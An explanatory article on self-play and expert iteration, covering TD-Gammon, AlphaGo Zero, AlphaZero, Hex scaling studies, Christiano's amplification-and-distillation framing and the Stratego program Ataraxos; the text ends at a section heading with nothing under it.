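# Self-play and expert iteration: how AI models build on what their predecessors learned

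## Models that learn from their own best work

Self-play and expert iteration are methods for training an AI system on material it has produced itself. In self-play, a program supplies its own opponents or problems. In expert iteration, a program uses extra computation to find better moves or answers than it would give immediately, then trains to give the better ones directly. Researchers developed both methods largely through work on board games. Developers of language models, the programs behind chatbots, now use closely related methods to train their models in mathematics and programming.

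Backgammon is a simple example of the loop. A program plays both sides, at first moving at random, until one side wins by getting all its checkers off the board. A training procedure then adjusts the program to rate the positions leading to the win a little higher for the winner, and the adjusted program plays the next game. Gerald Tesauro built such a program, TD-Gammon, at IBM in the early 1990s. *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* (Tesauro, 1995) reports that it eventually came within one point of a former world champion over 40 games.

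### How such a program works

TD-Gammon is a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights. Its input is a description of the board, mainly counts of the checkers at each location. These numbers pass through a layer of simple units, each of which adds up its inputs, converts the total to a number between 0 and 1 and passes it on. Each connection between units has a weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Training changes only the weights, so they hold everything the network has learned. The network contains no rulebook or file of old games.

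TD-Gammon's network produced four numbers, which estimated the chances that White or Black would win an ordinary game or a "gammon", which counts double because the loser has not taken off a single checker. Such a forecast is called a value estimate. A policy is the rule a program uses to pick its next move, usually expressed as a probability for each option. TD-Gammon got its policy from its value estimates by scoring the position after every legal move and playing the move with the best score.

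The reward is the number that arrives when the game is over, and reinforcement learning is training on rewards. Nobody marks the right move in each position, as a teacher would in supervised learning. The hard part is sharing out the credit. A game between people usually runs to 50 or 60 turns, the reward comes after the last of them, and any of the earlier moves may have decided it. Tesauro used a method of Richard Sutton's, temporal-difference learning, which does not wait for the end. After each move it compares the network's new estimate with the one before and treats the difference as an error in the earlier estimate:

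$$w_{t+1}-w_t=\alpha\,(Y_{t+1}-Y_t)\sum_{k=1}^{t}\lambda^{t-k}\,\nabla_w Y_k$$

$w$ stands for the weights, $Y_t$ for the estimate at step $t$, and $\alpha$ for a small number that limits the size of each adjustment. If the network gives White a 60% chance of winning and, one move later, 70%, the bracket is 0.1. The gradient $\nabla_w Y_k$ gives the direction in which the weights must move to raise the estimate for position $k$. Because the bracket is positive, the formula raises the estimate of White's chances in the positions that the game has just passed through. The factor $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, makes the correction smaller for earlier positions. At the end of the game, the actual result replaces the next estimate in the bracket. Without this step, the network would only be correcting its guesses against each other, and they could agree perfectly while having nothing to do with who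 wins.

Programs can also look ahead before they move. Tree search tries each legal move, then each reply to it, and so on. It estimates the value of the positions where it stops and works back to the most promising first move. The tree grows fast because each turn adds many branches. Tesauro put the number at 8 to 10 in checkers, 30 to 40 in chess and several hundred in backgammon, where each of 21 possible dice rolls allows about 20 moves. TD-Gammon therefore searched very little, and the quality of its play depended mostly on how well it evaluated positions.

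A language model is also a neural network, but a vastly larger one. Given some text, it outputs a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. The software around it picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. These probabilities are a policy over words instead of moves. A base model is a language model that has only learned to predict text and has not yet been through reinforcement learning. It starts far ahead of a backgammon network that moves at random, because it has already learned from an enormous amount of human writing. This makes it harder to tell later whether the model discovered something or had read it.

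### Three kinds of lineage

A model lineage is a chain of models, or of saved stages of one model (checkpoints), in which each learns from or carries on from what earlier ones produced. The next model in the chain is called the successor. This definition covers three different arrangements, and a claim about one may not hold for the others.

TD-Gammon's training continually updates a single network. Each successor is the same network one game later, with weights close to their previous values. No separate step is needed to transfer what it learned, and bad habits persist along with good ones. AlphaGo Zero, the Go program DeepMind published in 2017, also kept updating one network.

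A developer can instead discard the weights and train a new network from scratch on the games or answers its predecessor produced. The new network can learn only what those games or answers show. If the old network could have handled a position well but the position never came up, that ability isn't passed on. Some of the old network's quirks may disappear in the same way. With language models, starting fresh can also mean returning to the same base model each round and training it on the latest batch of good answers.

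In a looser chain, a released model helps to make the next release. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of FineWeb-Edu, a collection of web text. Its makers had Meta's Llama 3 rate pages for educational value, trained a classifier on those ratings and kept the pages that scored well. Training on the selection instead of the unfiltered text raised results on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, by 12%. Llama 3's ratings shape what a model learns from this collection, even if Llama 3 wrote none of the text. A new release usually also differs from the last one in size and in much of its data, so it is hard to say how much of any gain comes from the older model's contribution.

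Yang and colleagues use the term self-improvement only for loops that run without continuing human correction and in which each round builds on earlier results. Such a loop may still use a separate judge or a teacher model. TD-Gammon's training meets this definition, but a series of commercial releases does not as long as people choose what goes into each one.

The psychologist Michael Tomasello used the term "ratchet effect", after the toothed device that turns in one direction only, for the way human culture builds on improvements without losing them. In the passage that Mesoudi and Thornton (2018) quote in *What is cumulative cultural evolution?*, someone invents a crude version of a tool, a later user improves it, and others copy the improved version, perhaps for many generations, until somebody improves it again. This process requires people to come up with improvements and select among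 them. *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, a 2022 paper that Tomasello co-wrote, explains that people keep the better modifications and leave the worse ones behind. People must also pass on each improvement faithfully enough for it to last until the next one arrives. The result is cumulative culture, whose products can exceed what any one person could invent alone. Copying by itself does not produce it. Meerkat pups learn from adults to eat hard-boiled eggs, which experimenters had introduced, but they don't build on what they learn. Homing pigeons did improve over generations in one experiment, where researchers flew them in pairs and kept replacing the more experienced bird with a novice. Over five such generations, their routes became shorter than those of birds that flew without replacements. But Mesoudi and Thornton point out that animals in experiments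 of this kind could improve only one trait, up to a fixed optimum.

### Samuel's checkers program and TD-Gammon

Arthur Samuel of IBM wrote his first checkers program in 1952, and one that learned in 1955. The learning program searched some moves ahead and scored positions with a weighted sum of features that Samuel thought might matter, such as the difference in pieces. It learned by playing another version of itself and adjusting its weights to bring a position's score closer to the score that a search gave one full move later. Samuel (1959) reported in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers* that 8 or 10 hours of machine play were enough for a program to outplay the person who wrote it.

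The program soon became more famous than that result justified. In 1962 it beat Robert Nealey, whom IBM billed as one of the country's foremost players. The University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy* notes that Nealey had not yet won even the Connecticut title. He threw away a draw with an elementary mistake, then missed another chance to draw when the program blundered. Nealey took the rematch with one win and five draws. In 1966 the two contenders for the world championship played four games each against the program and won all eight. Samuel acknowledged in *Some Studies in Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers. II* that it still could not outplay masters. The legend persisted anyway, and in 1992 a member of Canada's research funding council, explaining why a checkers project had been denied funding, asked whether Samuel hadn't solved the game thirty years before.

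During long runs of self-play, Samuel's program sometimes got worse, and he had to set its largest weight to zero before it would improve again. He thought this jolted it out of a dead end. The program may instead have got worse because his method had no reward. It adjusted each score towards later scores and never towards the result of a game. Samuel saw that a program could satisfy this rule by giving every position the same score. He tried to prevent this by fixing a large weight on piece advantage, but the other weights could still cancel it out.

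TD-Gammon learned from the results of its games, and Tesauro could compare it with his earlier program, Neurogammon, which had learned from recorded expert games and won the backgammon event at the 1989 International Computer Olympiad. His first self-taught networks received only the raw board, with no hints about strategy. Their early games lasted hundreds or even thousands of moves. Within a few thousand games, the networks learned basics such as hitting exposed checkers and playing safe, and after some tens of thousands they learned subtler ideas. After 200,000 games of self-play, the best of these networks played about as well as Neurogammon.

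To improve the program further, Tesauro brought back some human knowledge by adding Neurogammon's hand-designed features to the input. The result, TD-Gammon 1.0, lost 13 points over 51 games against three leading players in 1991. Version 2.0, with more training and a shallow search, lost 7 points over 38 games in 1992. Version 2.1 lost by a single point to Bill Robertie, who trailed until the last of their 40 games.

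The experts' study of individual moves is better evidence of the program's skill than the results of a few dozen games, which depend partly on dice. Kit Woolsey, then ranked third in the world, analysed dozens of games and called the program's positional judgement "far better than mine". He still thought he was better in certain technical positions, where a person can calculate the answer.

TD-Gammon also changed how people play. For 30 years, experts with an opening roll of 2-1, 4-1 or 5-1 had moved a checker from their 6 point to their 5 point, which risks a hit in return for a chance at a strong position. The program favoured moving one of the two rearmost checkers from the 24 point to the 23. It compared the two moves by playing each resulting position to the end thousands of times with new dice rolls, and its own choice did better. A few top players tried it and did well in tournaments,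 and by 1995 the old move had virtually disappeared from tournament play. The program's test was somewhat circular, since TD-Gammon played both sides of every trial game, but the rules decided who won, and the tournaments were a separate check.

Tesauro credited the dice with part of this success. They force the game into positions that neither side would have chosen, so the network learns from a wide range of them. Without chance, a program that plays only itself may keep to a narrow range of positions and settle on a very poor strategy that happens to work against itself. Researchers had already seen this happen in checkers and Go. Tesauro expected that self-taught programs for games like chess would need another source of randomness.

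TD-Gammon's opening move was a small discovery in a game that people had played for thousands of years. How much have later loops discovered in other games and in mathematics? It also matters where such loops stop improving and why, since Samuel's program got worse and Tesauro's best versions needed features that a person had designed. Backgammon also has a perfect verifier (the general term for whatever judges an output), because its rules instantly determine the winner of every game. A proof checker or a set of software tests can do a similar job for a language model, but nothing similar exists for a business plan or a history essay, so another question is whether a loop can keep improving without such a verifier.

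## Expert iteration step by step

TD-Gammon searched very little and learned only to forecast results. Expert iteration adds a much deeper search to the training loop, so the network also has better moves to copy. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) named the method in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* and tested it on Hex, a game in which two players take turns placing stones on a grid of hexagons, each trying to connect their own two sides of the board. DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero.

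### The loop and its results in Hex

The method uses two players. The apprentice is a neural network that immediately gives a probability for every move. The expert is a tree search that takes much longer and uses the apprentice's probabilities to decide which moves to explore. If $\hat\pi_i$ stands for the apprentice after round $i$ and $\pi_i^*$ for the expert built on it, round $i$ goes like this:

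1. The old apprentice $\hat\pi_{i-1}$ plays against itself, and the program saves positions from the games.
2. The old expert $\pi_{i-1}^*$ searches from each saved position and records which moves it prefers.
3. A new apprentice $\hat\pi_i$ trains to predict those preferences.
4. The search takes the new apprentice as its guide, which makes a new expert $\pi_i^*$.

Anthony and colleagues first tried the method without its last step, which amounts to ordinary imitation of a fixed expert. Their starting expert was plain Monte Carlo tree search, which runs thousands of simulated games from the current position. Each simulation follows moves already in the tree, adds a new position, finishes the game with random moves and passes the result back up the path. Moves that do well get more of the later simulations, and the program plays the move with the most visits. After training on several hundred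 thousand of the expert's moves, a network that did no search won 87 of 162 games against it.

They then used this network to guide the search. The guided search beat the plain one in 97% of games, even though consulting the network halved the search's speed. A plain search with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against the original, so the network improved play far more than spending the same computing time on extra simulations would have.

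The final expert played MoHex 1.0, from a family of programs that had won every Computer Games Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. On a 9×9 board, with 10,000 simulations a move on each side, the expert won 75.3% of games. It won 59.3% when MoHex had ten times as many simulations, and 55.6% when MoHex had 4 seconds a move, more than six times as long as the expert needed.

A newer version, MoHex 2.0, was not available for the comparison. It was about 250 Elo stronger than MoHex 1.0 on 11×11 boards, and usually a little less than that on smaller ones. Elo is a rating scale on which the difference between two players predicts their results:

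$$E_i=\frac{1}{1+10^{(r_j-r_i)/400}}$$

Here $r_i$ and $r_j$ are the two ratings, and $E_i$ is player $i$'s expected score per game, with a draw counting as half. A score of 75.3% corresponds to a 194-point lead, so MoHex 2.0 may well have been the better player with an equal number of simulations. Anthony and colleagues concluded only that their program was competitive with the best.

### What sets the speed of progress

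They traced the speed of learning to the gap in strength between the expert and the apprentice, which limits how much a round can gain, and to the share of that gap that training recovers. If the search plays 200 Elo better than the network and training recovers half the gap, the next network is 100 Elo stronger.

A search with too few simulations may not improve on the network's policy, and AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero, has no guarantee that it will. *Evaluating Game Difficulty in Tetris Block Puzzle* (2026) gives this as the reason for a variant called Gumbel AlphaZero, which draws a set of candidate moves and repeatedly drops the weaker ones. Wu (2019), in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, describes the same problem for KataGo, an open-source Go program, where a short search mostly repeats the network's preferences and so gives the network little to learn from.

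Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on eight graphics cards and tried to save computation by searching less in positions where more search seemed unlikely to change the preferred moves. For the same average amount of search, the results came closer to those of a deep search, but the programs trained on them ended up roughly 60 to 100 Elo weaker. One possible reason is that the results in easy positions agreed with a deep search because the network already predicted the moves that a deep search would prefer.

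How well the network plays after training depends partly on what it copies. Anthony and colleagues trained one network to predict the expert's chosen move and another to predict the share of simulations that each move received. The two were about equally good at predicting the expert's choice, but the second was about 50 Elo stronger. Unlike the chosen move alone, the shares show when the search divided its simulations almost evenly between two moves, in which case picking the wrong one does little harm. Training on three further batches of 100,000 positions added 120 Elo.

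The networks in these experiments started from fresh weights in each round. Keeping positions from earlier rounds worked substantially better than discarding them.

### AlphaGo Zero's network, search and training

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, began with random weights and used no human games. For a board position $s$, their network with weights $\theta$ produces two outputs:

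$$(\mathbf p, v)=f_\theta(s)$$

The policy $\mathbf p$ is a list of 362 probabilities, one for each point on the board and one for passing. The value $v$ is a forecast of the result for the player about to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. A value of 0.2 corresponds to a 60% chance of winning.

The search keeps three numbers for each move $a$ it might make in position $s$. $P(s,a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(s,a)$ is the number of simulations that have gone through it, and $Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions those simulations reached. At each step, a simulation takes the move with the highest total of

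$$Q(s,a)+c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b N(s,b)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

The first part favours moves that have turned out well. The second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has rarely tried, and the constant $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the balance between the two parts. When the simulation reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, the network evaluates it, and the program updates $N$ and $Q$ along the path. The program uses $v$ instead of playing random moves to the end of the game.

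Suppose 100 simulations have gone through a position and $c_{\text{puct}}$ is 1. Move A has a network probability of 0.6, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, for a total of $0.10+0.6\times10/81\approx0.17$. Move B has a probability of only 0.05, but its 4 visits have averaged 0.20, for a total of $0.20+0.05\times10/5=0.30$. The next simulation therefore tries B. If B's average stays high, B will get more visits. If the search finds a strong reply to B, its average will fall and A will get the visits again.

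After 1,600 simulations, the program turns the visit counts into probabilities:

$$\pi_a=\frac{N(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b N(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

The "temperature" $\tau$ controls how strongly the probabilities favor the most visited move. At $\tau=1$, each move's probability is its share of the visits. If B ends up with 1,200 of the 1,600 visits, its search probability is 0.75, compared with the network's original 0.05. Training on this position then teaches the network to rate B much higher.

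Tesauro had expected that self-taught programs would need some source of randomness in games without dice. AlphaGo Zero had two sources: it chose the first 30 moves of each game at random, weighted by the search probabilities, and it added random noise to the network's move probabilities at the start of every search. The noise meant that the search might try even a move to which the network gave a very low probability.

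Training adjusts the weights to reduce a single number, the loss:

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

In the first term, $z$ is the actual result, +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. If the player won, a forecast of 0.2 gives $(1-0.2)^2=0.64$, and a forecast closer to 1 gives less. The second term compares the search probabilities $\boldsymbol\pi$ with the network's probabilities $\mathbf p$. It multiplies each move's search probability by the logarithm of the network's probability, then adds up the products. With the minus sign in front, the total is smallest when the two sets of probabilities match. Move B contributes 2.25 to this total when the network gives it a probability of 0.05, and 0.22 when the network gives it 0.75. In the last term, $\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ is the sum of the squares of all the weights and $c$ is a small constant,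 0.0001. This term keeps the weights from growing large, which makes the network less likely to memorise particular games.

The search probabilities are based partly on the network's own forecasts, so they can contain the same errors. The rules of Go alone determine the result $z$, which therefore provides the outside check that Samuel's checkers program lacked.

The first full run took about three days and 4.9 million games. The resulting program beat AlphaGo Lee, the version that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, by 100 games to 0. A second run with a larger network lasted 40 days and 29 million games. *AlphaGo Zero* (Silver and Hassabis, 2017), DeepMind's announcement of the program, reports that each round brought only a small improvement.

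### What the search added and what the weights held

After the 40-day run, AlphaGo Zero had a rating of 5,185 with 5 seconds of search per move. Without search, when the network played the move to which it gave the highest probability, the rating was 3,055.

By the Elo formula, a difference of 2,130 points means the network alone would win about one game in 210,000. That figure is a rough extrapolation from matches between players closer in strength. The formula was fairly accurate for a smaller gap. AlphaGo Master, an earlier version that had learned partly from human games, was rated at 4,858, so AlphaGo Zero should have scored about 87% against it. AlphaGo Zero won 89 games in a 100-game match with more thinking time.

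AlphaGo Fan, the complete system that defeated the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, had a rating of 3,144. It used search, ran on 176 graphics processors and had learned from expert games. AlphaGo Zero's network alone, without searching ahead, was rated only 89 points lower, so it would be expected to win about 37% of games against AlphaGo Fan. Its ability was all in its weights, which had been random 40 days earlier and improved as each successive network learned to produce immediately some of what its predecessor had needed a search to find.

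The other 2,130 points came from the search and disappear without it. The network could not have learned all of this from its training games, because each search in them lasted about 0.4 seconds instead of 5. But a gap remains even when the search is as short as it was in training. MuZero is a later DeepMind program that also learns to predict the consequences of its moves. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019) reports a consistent gap between its play with and without search throughout training on the video game Ms. Pac-Man. Longer searches helped much more in Go than in Ms. Pac-Man.

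### Testing each successor

In AlphaGo Zero, the best network so far produced all the training games. After every 1,000 training steps, the latest checkpoint played 400 games against that network and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The researchers set the bar above 50% to avoid promoting a network that had merely been lucky.

These games cannot be drawn, so if two players are equal, the number of wins for each behaves like the number of heads in 400 coin tosses. The average is 200 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{400\times0.5\times0.5}=10$. A candidate needs at least 221 wins, which is a little over two standard deviations above the average. A candidate equal to its opponent wins that many about 2% of the time. A candidate that wins 45% of games on average passes less than once in 10,000 attempts.

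The test also rejected some real improvements. A 55% score corresponds to a lead of $400\log_{10}(0.55/0.45)\approx35$ Elo, so a candidate whose true lead is that size fails about half the time. These rejections did little harm because training continued from the same weights whether or not the checkpoint passed, and another candidate was ready 1,000 steps later.

DeepMind dropped the test within months. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to chess and shogi with AlphaZero, which kept a single network and always used its latest weights to produce games. At Go, AlphaZero beat the version of AlphaGo Zero trained for three days by 60 games to 40. This shows that a loop can reach this level without the test, but the margin doesn't measure the effect of dropping it, because AlphaZero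 also trained on twice as many positions per step and differed in other ways.

Anthony and colleagues also found such a test unnecessary in Hex, and it would have taken too much computation. In the 9×9 Go experiments of *SAI* (2019), each new network took over automatically after 2,000 games, and learning was still fast and stable, except perhaps in the first few generations. KataGo kept a more lenient test of 100 wins in 200 games, which an equally strong player passes slightly more than half the time.

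To keep its gains, a program needs some way to get rid of bad changes, but this doesn't have to be a formal contest between each generation and the last. In these programs, much of the correction comes from the training data. If an update makes the network give a bad move too high a probability, later searches can find better alternatives, and the player who makes the move tends to lose. The next updates then push the move's probability back down.

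Replacing the whole network is riskier than a routine update. Braun's chess program published routine updates without a match, but it also switched from a small network to a larger one trained separately on the same stored games. At first it decided when to switch by comparing the two networks' training losses. The larger network had received extra training on those games, so its loss made it seem stronger than it was. The program therefore switched to a network about 270 Elo weaker than the one in use, with an expected score of about 17% against it. Braun then required candidates to score at least 48% in two consecutive matches.

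### Why the gains shrink

Jones (2021), *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on Hex boards from 3×3 to 9×9. A version of MoHex plays perfectly on these boards, so Jones could set perfect play at zero Elo and measure how far below it each network played. The training runs all followed a rough S-shape, starting near random play, then climbing and ending on a plateau.

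During the climb, the best networks gained about 500 Elo for every tenfold increase in training computation, or about 150 for every doubling. For a project that uses the same amount of computation each day, each gain of 150 points therefore takes twice as long as the last. After its first day, the project needs one more day to gain 150 points, two days for the next 150 and four for the 150 after that.

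Jones summed this up with the rule of thumb that a player with twice as much computation as its opponent wins about two thirds of the games, though the fitted slope gives 70%. A player with twice the computation also wins two thirds of the time in a toy game where each player draws one random number per unit of computation and the highest number wins. Perhaps a Hex program is also, in effect, drawing from a pool of strategies, and a new best one gets harder to find as the pool grows. Jones had no further evidence for this and acknowledged that the match might be a coincidence.

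In *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, Neumann and Gros (2022) ran similar experiments on Connect Four and Pentago, a game where players try to get five in a row on a board with rotating quarters. Their results work out at about 220 Elo per tenfold increase in computation, so the method does not always give 500 Elo. They also found that, with enough training, a network with ten times as many weights was about 350 Elo stronger. Training a network of a given size for longer gave smaller and smaller gains until its strength reached a limit. Larger networks had higher limits, until they approached perfect play.

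No player can improve beyond perfect play. On a 9×9 Hex board, Jones's fastest run reached it in less than three hours on one graphics card, and a network with two layers of 512 units was large enough. Each step up in board size multiplied the necessary computation by about seven, so in larger games the available computation or the size of the network will probably limit the player before it reaches perfect play.

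Jones also compared computation spent on training with computation spent on search during play. On the 9×9 board, a network trained with ten times as much computation could play at the same strength with about one-fifteenth of the search, down to a minimum of a single position. He was surprised that training could replace search so easily, because a search only has to solve the position on the board, while training has to find weights that work for every position. This comparison is between different networks at equal strength, and a larger search could still substantially improve even a better-trained network's play.

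Progress can also stop well short of perfect play, even while the search still finds much better moves than the network does alone. Braun's chess network had a rating of 1,658 on its own, about 2,456 with only 100 searches per move, and 3,251 with 100,000, although the last tenfold increase in search added just 137 points. Further training brought little improvement. Braun expected more of it to add only tens of points, though the program was still roughly 400 points below the top of the scale used to rate it.

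That run was therefore probably limited by how much the network could learn from its training games. The network may have been too small, or the games too few or too old. Deeper searches during training might also have given it better moves to copy. In a short trial, a larger network grown from the existing one caught up with it but did not clearly surpass it, so the cause is still unknown.

### Amplification and distillation

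Paul Christiano's *AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification* (2017) describes the loop in terms that also apply outside games. The search amplifies the network by running it many times to reach a better decision than a single run gives. Training then distils these decisions into the network, so that it can come close to them without the search. Each improvement in the network also improves the search, so the network "chases this moving target". The loop converges to a fixed point, a policy that the amplification step no longer changes.

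Christiano works on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Nobody knows how to write a reward that captures everything people care about, and he saw the loop as a possible way around this. A developer might instead start with a system whose aims are good enough and amplify it in a way that preserves those aims. The system could split a hard question into parts and have a copy of itself answer each one, or it could think for longer. Christiano did not think tree search towards a simple goal in the real world would be safe in this way.

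Critics objected that preserving the aims during amplification is not enough, because distillation can lose them too. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor; capabilities versus alignment*, gave the example of a Go program that wrongly gives high values to some bad positions, so its search skilfully steers towards them. Further play from those positions shows that the values were wrong, and training corrects them. But the network copies the search only approximately, and loses a little of both the skill and the aim of winning. Mennen argued that AlphaGo Zero works because each round of search restores more than the copying lost, and that other loops would have to do the same.

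This is easier in Go because, as a commenter on Christiano's post pointed out, somebody eventually wins the game, which keeps the network's estimates tied to real outcomes. A system that answers questions by consulting copies of itself has no equivalent result to correct it.

Even in a game, training directly preserves only what the loss measures. AlphaGo Zero gets $z=+1$ whether it wins by half a point or by 50, so the loss does not reward keeping a large lead. Wu also trained KataGo's network to predict the final score and the eventual owner of each point on the board, which made it learn faster.

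Braun's program got worse at finishing games when endgames dropped out of its main training data. An early design left the late stages of long games out of the main training examples and searched them only briefly, to save computation and to keep long endings from dominating the data. The program then often failed to turn winning positions into wins before the move limit. At the worst point, around 30% of games hit that limit. These games had no real result to learn from, so the program used an estimate from a shallow search instead, and these unreliable labels made its endgame play even worse. The program learned to finish games again after Braun restored the fully searched endgames, though several other settings changed at the same time.

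## Superhuman knowledge from self-play in games, and its gaps

A program's rating measures how often it wins, not the knowledge it uses to win. The first chess programs to beat world champions did so by applying evaluation rules written by people to an enormous number of positions. *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) therefore separates computing power from two other sources of superhuman play, both of which it counts as superhuman knowledge: knowledge that people lack, and new ways of reasoning with knowledge that people already have.

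The claim is easier to check if superhuman knowledge is defined more strictly, as something correct that people did not know and that a player can use beyond the position where the program found it. TD-Gammon's opening move, which tournament players took up, meets this definition. A single brilliant move, such as AlphaGo's 37th in one of its 2016 games against Lee Sedol, is a more doubtful case. That move astonished Lee and the commentators. It was new and evidently good, but it becomes knowledge in this sense only when someone can tell which other positions call for a similar move.

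### What AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learned

Go players study joseki, standard sequences of moves in a corner that give both sides a fair result. Silver and colleagues recorded when five joseki first appeared in AlphaGo Zero's three-day training run, and which corner sequences it played most often at each stage. After 10 hours it most often played a weak move, and after 47 hours a corner invasion that is also common in professional games. Later it found a previously unknown variation of that invasion and played it more often than the original.

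AlphaGo Zero's games improved much as a human student's do. At 3 hours it captured stones greedily, like a beginner. By 19 hours it had learned the basics of territory and of keeping groups of stones alive, and by 70 hours it was playing complicated, balanced games with several fights at once. But it was surprisingly late to understand ladders, in which one player chases the other's stones diagonally across the board and the result depends on whether another stone stands in the way, perhaps at the far side. Beginners learn ladders in their first lessons, whereas AlphaGo Zero understood them only much later in training, when it could already play well. Ladders may have been hard because they can run for dozens of moves before anything is captured, which is a long way for a search guided by a poor network to look ahead.

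The researchers gave AlphaGo Zero the rules of Go, the grid shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important, but no strategy. To see what human games would have added, they trained an identical network to predict the moves of human experts. It predicted 60.4% of them correctly in a test, and it predicted professionals' moves better than the self-taught network did. But the self-taught player beat it within the first 24 hours of training, so AlphaGo Zero's strength did not come from matching expert human play as closely as possible.

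Nobody has solved Go, so the only evidence that the new corner sequences are correct is that the program that prefers them wins. This is good evidence about the program's play as a whole, but weaker evidence about any one sequence.

*Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) used probes to study what a chess network computes. When the network evaluates a board, each layer turns the position into a long list of numbers. A probe is a weighted sum of those numbers, fitted to predict a concept that people have a name for, such as whether a pawn has a clear path to the far side or how safe the king is. If a probe fitted to the internal numbers predicts the concept better than one fitted to the raw board, the network has computed something closely related to it. The researchers fitted probes for a wide range of concepts at every layer and at many checkpoints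 to record when each concept appeared during training and in which layers.

AlphaZero developed many human concepts without ever seeing a human game. Many of them emerged at about the same point early in training, when the program's choice of moves was also changing fast. The researchers also tried to reproduce the network's value estimates from human concepts alone. Early in training, the count of pieces accounted for most of an estimate. King safety and mobility, which is how freely the pieces can move, became important only relatively late. A second training run followed almost the same course, which suggests that the game itself strongly influences the order in which these concepts develop.

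AlphaZero learned chess in a different order from people, however. Early masters nearly always opened by advancing the king's pawn, and their successors gradually tried more first moves, whereas AlphaZero began by trying every first move and then narrowed its choice. The probes reconstructed the human concepts incompletely, and they show only a correlation, so AlphaZero may compute something like king safety without using it as a person would. Because each probe tests for a human concept, the probes also cannot find concepts that people lack.

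Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned but that were missing from human games. They took positions where AlphaZero's search had settled on one plan over another and looked for a direction in the network's internal numbers that distinguished the two plans, using as few of the numbers as possible. They treated each direction as a candidate concept and kept it only if it contained information present in the network's representation of AlphaZero's games and missing from its representation of human games. The human games had more varied board positions, so the difference did not arise simply because AlphaZero visited more kinds of position. A candidate also had to be teachable, meaning that another network that did not yet have the concept had to play better after training on examples of it.

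Four of the world's leading grandmasters tried chess puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles. All four chose AlphaZero's move more often on the new puzzles than on the first ones. In one position, most strong players would capture a pawn with a rook and keep attacking the king, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to the first rank to regroup on the other side of the board. The grandmasters' comments suggested that they understood and appreciated such plans.

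This is the most direct test of whether people can take knowledge out of a self-taught network and use it elsewhere, but it had only four participants, and some of the gain may have come from practice with the format. The score also measured agreement with AlphaZero rather than correctness. AlphaZero is far stronger than any grandmaster, so its choice is usually a good guide to the best move, but it can be wrong.

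Go offers a much larger sample. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves by professional players from 1950 to 2021. A superhuman program compared the winning chances after each move with the chances after the moves it would have played, which required generating 58 billion alternative patterns of play. Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. They also played more novel moves, meaning moves not found in earlier recorded games, and those moves became associated with better decisions than before.

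A study of this kind cannot isolate the cause. A program also judged the play, so a professional who memorised that program's openings would score better without understanding anything new. Still, the novel moves make it hard to argue that superhuman programs were merely faster at applying what professionals already knew.

### Ataraxos and Stratego

Both players see the whole board in Go and chess, but in Stratego each side secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. The pieces can be arranged in more than $10^{33}$ ways. DeepMind's program DeepNash, published in 2022, trained on about 5.5 billion games but did not reach the level of the best players. At the 2023 world championship it won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

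In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) describe Ataraxos, a program that did far better than DeepNash with far fewer resources. It learned from 163 million games against itself. Training took 16 graphics processors for a week, plus four more for four days to train a separate network that guesses the opponent's hidden pieces. The researchers put the cost at under $8,000 and estimated that training DeepNash would have cost $3 million to $4.5 million at 2025 prices.

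Ataraxos then played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion whom another veteran calls the best player ever. It won 15, lost 1 and drew 4. The conditions favoured Niemeijer, who could prepare between games over three weeks and knew that the program would not adapt to him. He also earned a fixed fee plus $100 for each win and $50 for each draw. At the 2025 world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 games against attendees.

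Its style was unfamiliar. Players noticed that it often hid its flag in a back corner, which people consider hard to defend, and placed valuable pieces near the front. It bluffed in ways they thought too risky and avoided some bluffs they often used. It could also seem uncannily lucky, always having the right piece in the right place.

These habits may be superhuman knowledge, but the match result does not show that any one of them is. Ataraxos might win because of its corner flags or in spite of them. Stratego also has hidden information, so the value of a choice depends on how often the player makes it. A corner flag may work because opponents cannot be sure it is there, and a person who put the flag in the corner every time would not be doing what Ataraxos does. No one has yet had Stratego players learn from the program and then try new positions, as was done with the chess grandmasters.

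### A trap that beats superhuman Go programs

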